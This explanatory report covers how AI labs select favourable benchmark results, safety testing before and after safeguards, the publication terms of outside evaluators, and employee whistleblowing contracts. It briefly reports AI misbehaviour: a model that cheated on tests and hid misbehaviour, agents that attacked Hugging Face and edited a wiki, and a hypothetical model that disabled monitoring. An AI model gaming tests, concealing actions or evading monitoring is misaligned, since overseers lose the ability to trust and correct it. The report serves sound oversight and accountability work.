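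This explains much of the argument over the study's simulation. Singh and colleagues reported gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Those gains would require the scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. LMArena objected that the researchers had picked this spread arbitrarily, and the size of the gain does depend on it. LMArena itself estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an error of about 5 points per score in the simple calculation above.

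Singh and colleagues also tested the real leaderboard by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. It probably was, since margins of about 21 points imply a standard error near 11, and two such scores differ by about 12 on average. But a company exploits this noise when it picks the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and some of that gap may have been real.

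Fresh votes can correct the inflation. If the site combines 2,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, a 20-point gain from luck falls to about 10. If it discards the old votes, the gain disappears on average. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. According to LMArena, its policy by September 2025 was to treat the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. Developers could still test several versions and receive the results privately.

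### LeCun's "fudged" results

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He did not say that anyone had trained a model on test questions.

LeCun was senior and spoke under his own name, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* noted that he had recently denied having much to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He may have been repeating what colleagues had told him or what outsiders had already found. He was also unhappy with Meta's new management. His statement does go further than the public evidence in one respect, because "different benchmarks" suggests the practice was not limited to LMArena. If so, Meta's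 launch results may not have described any single model that people could use.

He added that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. If that is accurate, Meta's leadership took the matter more seriously than Zuckerberg's relaxed remarks to Patel implied.

| Evidence | Allegation it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forum post | Managers proposed training on test questions | Whether the author worked at Meta and whether anyone followed the proposal |
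| LMArena's ranking of the released Maverick, and Zuckerberg's remarks | Meta advertised the rating of a version it did not release | Who decided this and whether they meant to mislead |
| Count of 27 private versions | Meta could choose among many tested versions | Their scores and how Meta chose |
| Cohere's duplicate submissions | Picking the better score can improve a model's rank | How much Meta gained |
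| LeCun's statement | Meta used different models for different benchmarks | Which benchmarks, and how he knew |

### Tests before and after safeguards

Safety results also depend on which version of a model a company tests. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters that block harmful answers. A test run before these safeguards are added measures what the model can do, and a test run afterwards measures what a user can get out of it.

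Suppose Norvane has two models. Without safeguards, one can answer 20% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions and the other 80%. With safeguards, both answer 4%. If Norvane publishes only the 4%, the models look equally safe, but an attacker who gets round the safeguards will learn far more from the second model. Publishing only the figures without safeguards is also misleading, because readers cannot tell whether the safeguards work. A model that still answers 50% of the questions with safeguards would look the same as one that answers 4%.

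In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of measurement on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions too mild to trigger a refusal. Then they rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon.

| Model | Correct answers to mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
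|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look alike when only knowledge is measured, while o1 looks like Gemini when only compliance is measured. Bowen and colleagues did not present this as a formal safety assessment, and a model that complies with a request may not give correct instructions for a weapon. But they worked only with models the public could use, so outsiders can measure at least some of what a company leaves out about its safeguards. Outsiders usually depend on the developer for information about the version of a model without safeguards.

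### Audits of what companies publish

Bowen and colleagues also checked what developers had reported about seven systems, all from 2024 or early 2025. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without clearly defining the term, and had published no results with safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave results only with safeguards. Meta claimed to have tested whether Llama 3.1 could help people make weapons, but offered little more than a sentence saying it had found no "meaningful uplift". The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model.

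OpenAI had not yet published a system card for Deep Research, a tool that looks up information and writes reports. It had said only that the underlying model, o3, posed a "medium" risk, and promised details later. Anyone can detect such a delay by comparing the dates of a launch and its system card. GPT-4o's card, for example, came almost three months after the model's launch. Outsiders can also see when a report is missing, but they can't tell from its absence whether DeepSeek withheld its tests of R1 or never ran any.

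Outsiders can also audit a company by examining its promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, whose researchers had led the leaderboard study, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores do not just reflect an impossible standard.

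These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also involve judgement. The scores do not directly show whether a company hid a result, but they help explain why outsiders find it hard to prove a broken promise. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can continue after a bad test without breaking that promise. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, which outsiders could establish by comparing the old and new texts.

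CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, scores companies on whether they disclose particular facts. For example, its report on Meta has an entry on whether the company notifies people that it trains on data from their use of its products. Such a score can show that a company gave no answer to a standard question, but it cannot reveal an unfavourable test that nobody knew to ask about.

### Omissions that leave no public trace

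Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 unreported versions only because Meta had tested them on a public website. They could not have done so if Meta had run the tests on its own computers, with its own staff as voters. Companies do most safety testing in-house, where outsiders cannot count the discarded runs, even if repeating a test suggests that the published score is too high.

An insider, or an evaluator with inside access, might be able to supply records of such runs, of refused papers and of overruled warnings. For Llama 4, the most useful records would be the scores of the 27 versions and the list of data that Meta used in post-training. The scores would show how much of the advertised rating came from luck and how much from quality. The data list could confirm or refute the anonymous post without anyone having to identify its author.

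## What may outside evaluators publish about a lab?

An outside evaluator who works inside a lab can see things the public cannot, such as discarded test runs and incidents the lab never announced. In return, the lab usually asks the evaluator to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing confidential information. In practice, the NDA also determines who reads the draft report, what the lab may cut, whether the evaluator may tell readers about the cuts, and whether the lab can block an unfavourable finding.

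Evaluators don't need a lab's permission to test a model that anyone can use. The nonprofit METR examined DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in early 2025 without the company's involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the developers. It accepts no payment for this work, but it does accept access to the models and free use of them.

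### One finding under different contracts

Suppose Norvane lets an evaluator read its internal logs, and the evaluator finds Ines's 18% figure, which the system card left out. If the contract requires Norvane's approval for any publication, Norvane can refuse. If Norvane may redact non-public information but not block the report, it can still cut the 18%, because that result is unpublished. The evaluator could at least warn readers if the contract allowed it to say that a redaction had weakened its conclusions. If Norvane may redact only customer data and details of the model's architecture, it cannot cut the 18%.

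Ines might also tell the evaluator about her refused draft over lunch. Under some contracts, the evaluator could not publish what she said without a document proving it or a formal statement from Norvane. Real labs and evaluators have agreed to versions of all these rules.

### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and noted that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. In a footnote, METR said it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the reviewers would look for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone.

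But the contract gave OpenAI more power than the informal understanding did. METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. OpenAI let METR publish some unflattering findings, including that the model cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. However, METR's overall conclusion was reassuring, so the episode does not show what OpenAI would have done with an alarming one.

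OpenAI describes this kind of independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods. Being free to choose their methods does not necessarily mean evaluators may publish what they find.

METR has sometimes revealed what such a review removed. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts from its August 2025 report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can't verify that, but they learn much more from his list than they would from a general assurance.

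### What a redaction statement covers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. METR states at the start that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

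The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves, and METR flagged a cut only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that several interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without being flagged. A reader could easily misread the opening statement as saying that almost nothing was missing.

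Companies could also leave the project silently at any point before approving the use of their information. If a fifth company had joined, received the worst assessment and withdrawn, METR's statement about the participating companies would still have been true, and readers would not have known about it. There is no evidence that this happened.

METR said it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. It also said it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful editor might make the same cut for purely scientific reasons, but readers cannot learn from a redaction statement that the evaluator chose to leave a claim out.

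An evaluator can sometimes read material that a lab withholds from the public. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used a version of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report that contained five passages missing from the public version. This resembles the independent check that McCaslin and colleagues recommend.

### Access to the Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, although the original plan was for two days, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They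 received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the investigators still could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the investigation to the single week of the attack. Redwood Research's copy of the joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives a somewhat longer period, from 26 June to 13 July.

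Either period started after the agents stopped editing the German wiki on 22 June, so the investigators could have examined every transcript from the agreed dates without seeing those edits. A date limit can keep an incident out of a report without any redaction for readers to question. OpenAI's own report covered about two months, though in less depth than METR's.

The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Reuters found that they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. The investigators also said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry about deterring other developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They described these decisions as their own judgement calls, whereas Carlini said Google's lawyers had required the changes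 of tone in his paper.

METR and Redwood accepted stricter publication terms for another OpenAI project that summer, a review of how the company monitored its internal agents. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The two projects overlapped, so OpenAI was applying different terms to the same organisations at once.

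### METR's agreement with Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

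On 15 October Anthropic announced an agreement for an embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and people. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

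Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Agreeing on the categories in advance makes it harder for Anthropic to justify cutting an unwelcome result after reading it.

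Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR is so far the only organisation at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval but receive less information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve what new evaluators publish while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship. New evaluators who want more freedom later therefore have a reason to avoid offending the company.

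### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

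A finding can be both unfavourable and confidential, so OpenAI could cite only confidentiality as its reason for cutting it. Apollo's right to describe the effect of the cuts is therefore a more useful safeguard than the ban on cutting findings "simply" because they are unfavourable.

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee told Apollo that a team had skipped a test, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as a log. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not the claim itself. The rule can prevent Apollo from publishing a mistaken rumour, but it also blocks a true account that the employee cannot prove.

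OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR article. An employee outside the approved group therefore cannot report a withheld result to Apollo confidentially.

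Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control over its report, but that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

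Transluce may not publish any results, good or bad, about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If it found in such a model the kind of behaviour that Axios' anonymous sources described in unreleased models, the public report could not include it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted findings.

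OpenAI plans to have METR assess its largest reinforcement-learning run, and METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares the publication terms of eight projects.

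| Evaluator and project | Lab's control over publication | What the lab may remove | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the post | Non-public information and conclusions that depended on it | METR disclosed the review and OpenAI's legal power |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | No approval right, but companies could leave silently | Any non-public information about the company | Whether cuts mattered to the conclusions |
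| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face | OpenAI gave feedback on the draft | OpenAI removed non-public information | Whether cuts mattered to the conclusions |
| METR and Redwood, monitoring at OpenAI | Only a broad summary could appear | Sensitive information | They could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | No veto | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Whether METR considers a redaction justified |
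| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve publication | Anything, since it can refuse approval | Not publicly specified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Employees' accounts need attestation or independent proof | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How cuts and refused attestations affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce has editorial control, except over internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI declined |

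### Why labs want limits, and what critics object to

The labs worry most that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. One evaluator may work with several competing companies, and people on site can come across sensitive information by accident. Reuters' sources said the companies had discussed having their employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic also fears that some safety information would help malicious users, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

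METR accepts much of this argument. It finds it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property, and it has its own confidentiality rules. It sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026). Clubic reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

As with some safety papers, a fact may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. An evaluator who can publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it has to ask readers for trust, which depends partly on whether the evaluator was free to reach a different conclusion.

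Critics compared the November agreements with Sam Altman's promise on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, whose group had found the wiki edits, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show what employees said to one another about a result before anyone wrote a formal account. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and had the final say over much of what they could examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

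The evaluators confirm some of this criticism. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo would like employee-level access, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

In October, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators. Two of them said OpenAI had cited their contact with evaluators when it fired them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had fired the three for mishandling sensitive information and that it agreed with their recommendations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that one of them,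 Tomek Korbak, feared OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end that relationship, since it included METR in the November programme. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the programme's conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI defended the programme as giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. She added that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and could request statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also said it wanted evaluators to uncover failures it had not anticipated. Approved lists and limits on models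 make that harder, because OpenAI has to decide what is relevant before it knows what the evaluators will find.

### Where an evaluator can take a concern

An evaluator may find a danger that the lab ignores and that the contract keeps out of the public report. For such cases, Charnock and colleagues propose that each lab make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the evaluator's findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As assessments mature, evaluators would take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the lab's own governance had failed to address them.

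Transluce's agreement already contains part of this procedure. Disputes about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee can read evidence the public cannot, and it may be able to correct the problem. But this route stays inside OpenAI, so readers could not tell whether the committee had rejected a serious warning.

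Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, keep editorial control and say whether redactions are material to their conclusions. The developer would have to respond publicly and state which recommendations it intended to adopt. If it ignored an unredacted warning, readers could see both the warning and the inadequate reply.

Evaluators who raise such concerns also need protection. OpenAI cannot dismiss a METR employee, but it can refuse METR access to future models. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Even an organisation that refuses payment from labs depends on them for access to unreleased models. A lab could also threaten to sue an evaluator for breaking the NDA.

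More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed a public letter in September that called for protecting evaluators from retaliation. Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts set out legal protections in advance, along with access rights and the evaluator's independence. They also want developers to explain any refusal to give the evaluator information, and to agree on procedures for when the law requires disclosure.

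A contract could protect an evaluator who reports a danger by forbidding the lab to end an assessment because of an unfavourable finding and by letting the evaluator report confidentially to a named public authority. The evaluator would also need a way to challenge a sudden loss of access. Even then, the lab could wait for the contract to expire and choose a more compliant evaluator. Continuous assessments, which Charnock and colleagues favour mainly because AI changes quickly, would also give the lab fewer chances to replace a critic quietly.

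## What do contracts and company policies let employees say?

An AI company can end an outside evaluator's access, but it has more power over its employees because it pays them and can dismiss them. Employees also sign contracts that limit what they may say, in some cases for life. Many companies' whistleblowing policies allow certain disclosures despite these contracts, mostly to people inside the company or to public authorities.

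### How three contract terms combine

Suppose Ines resigns from Norvane and wants to explain why. The NDA she signed when she joined still forbids her to reveal the 18% figure or the refused draft. It doesn't stop her from calling Norvane careless about safety if she relies only on public facts. A non-disparagement clause would forbid that too, including criticism of the publicly available system card.

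If Ines broke either promise, Norvane would normally have to bring a legal claim, which could draw attention to the figure it wanted to keep quiet. It would have a quicker remedy if her contract let it cancel her vested shares, which are shares she has already earned, usually by staying for an agreed time. Norvane could cancel them without bringing a claim first, and Ines would have to sue to challenge the decision.

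The threat works even if Norvane never carries it out. Suppose Ines holds vested shares worth $2 million and sees a 5% chance that the company would cancel them if she spoke. Speaking then has an expected cost of $100,000, before legal fees. If Norvane's shares don't trade on an exchange, staff may be able to sell only when the company arranges a sale. Norvane could leave Ines out of the sale, which is a milder penalty than cancelling her shares.

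Some employers offer departing staff extra pay in return for silence, and those who refuse keep what they have already earned. An employer that makes vested shares conditional on silence threatens to take back past pay. This threat tends to be greatest for long-serving employees, who often know the most.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees effectively had to sign a non-disparagement agreement that never expired or lose their vested equity, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*, a copy of a CNBC article. Those who signed could still lose the equity if they later criticised the company. Non-disparagement agreements are not unusual in Silicon Valley, as Cybernews' *OpenAI walks back restrictions in employee exit contracts* points out. OpenAI's were so restrictive because they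 threatened equity that people had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described Microsoft's tests in India, refused to sign OpenAI's nondisparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He said that refusing meant giving up his equity, which he told The New York Times was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* reports that at least one former employee put the loss at several times their family's net worth. By refusing, Kokotajlo remained free to criticise OpenAI, though he still had to keep its secrets.

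Vox reported the terms on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman apologised, saying he was "embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Vox then obtained records from former employees, including documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company "near-arbitrary" authority to claw back equity.

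Altman's signature shows that he formally approved the provision a year before he said he was unaware of it. It does not prove that he knew about it, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. Altman said OpenAI had never used the provision, which may well be true, but departing employees had no way of knowing that it never would.

On 23 May OpenAI sent a memo to former employees and shared it with current ones. The company said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and to release former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The memo therefore did not necessarily free former employees to criticise OpenAI if the company had also promised not to criticise them.

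The memo left confidentiality obligations in place. A former employee could now call OpenAI's testing careless without risking her equity, but she still could not reveal an unpublished test result to support the criticism.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which summarises a Washington Post report. They argued that staff could have faced penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators. They also said the agreements required staff to waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation. The SEC can pay people whose information leads to a successful case, so such a waiver would remove a financial reason to report.

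The complaint cited the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can count as impeding, even if the company never sues. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it would not let Ines send the 18% figure to a newspaper. The SEC would be interested in the figure mainly if Norvane had misled investors about it.

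OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Insiders complained that the NDAs appeared to require permission first. Both could be true if OpenAI's lawyers wrote a broad ban on disclosure without thinking about regulators. Whatever the lawyers intended, an employee reading the contract would have had reason to hesitate.

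The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy that tied equity to non-disparagement. The change helps people who leave now, but it does not settle whether the earlier agreements broke the rule. The whistleblowers requested an investigation in their letter, which is evidence of what they alleged but not a finding against the company.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies had already asked for broader protection on 4 June 2024. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo signed under his own name, but the four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Their open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which appears in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies to accept four principles:

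- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- It will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
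- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other procedures have failed.

OpenAI's May memo largely accepted the principle on non-disparagement. The demand about confidential information is much harder for a company to accept, because an employee who leaks could claim that the other procedures had failed when managers had only disagreed with her. The signatories tried to limit this danger by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

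Companies object that open disclosure would expose trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have used this argument to lobby against laws that contain whistleblower protections. Transformer acknowledges that executives have reason to fear that staff could release secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing". OpenAI (2026) also cites national security as a reason to keep forbidding current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

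As with safety papers, the objection is strongest when a finding is hard to separate from a trade secret, and much weaker when a result can be disclosed without the method behind it. Knowing that Norvane's model disabled monitoring in 18% of tests would not help a rival build anything, although the figure is confidential and publishing it would hurt Norvane. A company could protect its methods and still let staff disclose the general nature of a danger, much as Bommasani and colleagues recommend for developers themselves. An independent organisation like the one the signatories wanted could help settle disputes about which details are findings and which are methods.

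### What OpenAI's policy allows

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024. The version adopted in January 2026 covers employees, interns, agents and anyone else providing services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). The general definition of who is covered does not include former employees, but an appendix protects them where EU law requires it.

OpenAI staff can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line" run by the company's Compliance team. The company says it cannot see the technical data that would identify an anonymous caller. It bans retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating a colleague, but does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. An employee who got a bad review after making a complaint would therefore have to show that the review was not simply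 her manager's judgment of her work.

The policy also lets staff report to outside authorities, such as the SEC, Congress or California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. Journalists are not on that list, and OpenAI counts an unauthorised disclosure, "including media leaks", as misconduct that colleagues should report. Its EU appendix says the law there may protect a public disclosure in limited cases, for example if the authorities failed to act or evidence might disappear.

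OpenAI's examples of reportable matters don't include a misleading system card. An employee could probably still report one, but OpenAI's response would depend on how it classified the report. Omitting results from the card could be misconduct if it broke a law or company policy. In that case, OpenAI would open an investigation, aim to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally give an update within 30 days.

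The omission could instead count as an "AI Safety Concern", a category that includes gaps in launch procedures and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. Compliance reviews these concerns by consulting experts and asking whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but OpenAI does not treat this review as a formal investigation. Compliance can refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the company has made a legitimate business decision.

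If Norvane had the same policy and Ines complained under it, that review could establish that her manager's one-page summary had kept important information from the executives. But if the executives had known about the 18% and chosen to publish only the 4%, Compliance could find that the right people had made an informed decision. The review is designed to check who decided and what information they had, so it is poorly suited to a complaint that those people misled the public.

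AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive public one at any developer of leading AI models. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for better protection. It had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the three-page 2024 version, and it found that the new 13-page version at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

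The 2024 system relied heavily on OpenAI's legal team, whose duty is to the company. Giving Compliance the central role reduces that conflict of interest, but AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from lawyers and executives. AIWI also found no way for employees to appeal the outcome and no direct route to the board committee. The policy does not make clear whether employees could enforce its ban on retaliation in court beyond their existing legal rights. That matters because most OpenAI staff work "at will", as Transformer notes, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Dismissed employees may lose lucrative future payouts even if their vested equity is safe.

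OpenAI said in October 2026 that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. But an employee could raise a safety concern and breach confidentiality in the same conversation, and OpenAI's policy protects only raising the concern.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

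In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Anthropic wrote the published policy for employees and board members, though research partners and evaluators also seem able to use it.

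An outside company, NAVEX, supplies Anthropic's anonymous reporting tool, but the reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was co-founder Jared Kaplan when the policy came out. A complaint about the officer goes to Anthropic's president. The tool can help hide an employee's identity, but it does not put an independent person in charge of the complaint.

Anthropic says this anonymous channel is only for possible breaches of its safety commitments. An employee could use it to report a misleading system card if the omission broke the Responsible Scaling Policy. Otherwise, she could try a general forum for safety suggestions. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists this forum and an emergency channel for harmful uses of its services.

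A policy of this kind also covers less whenever the company drops a commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold.

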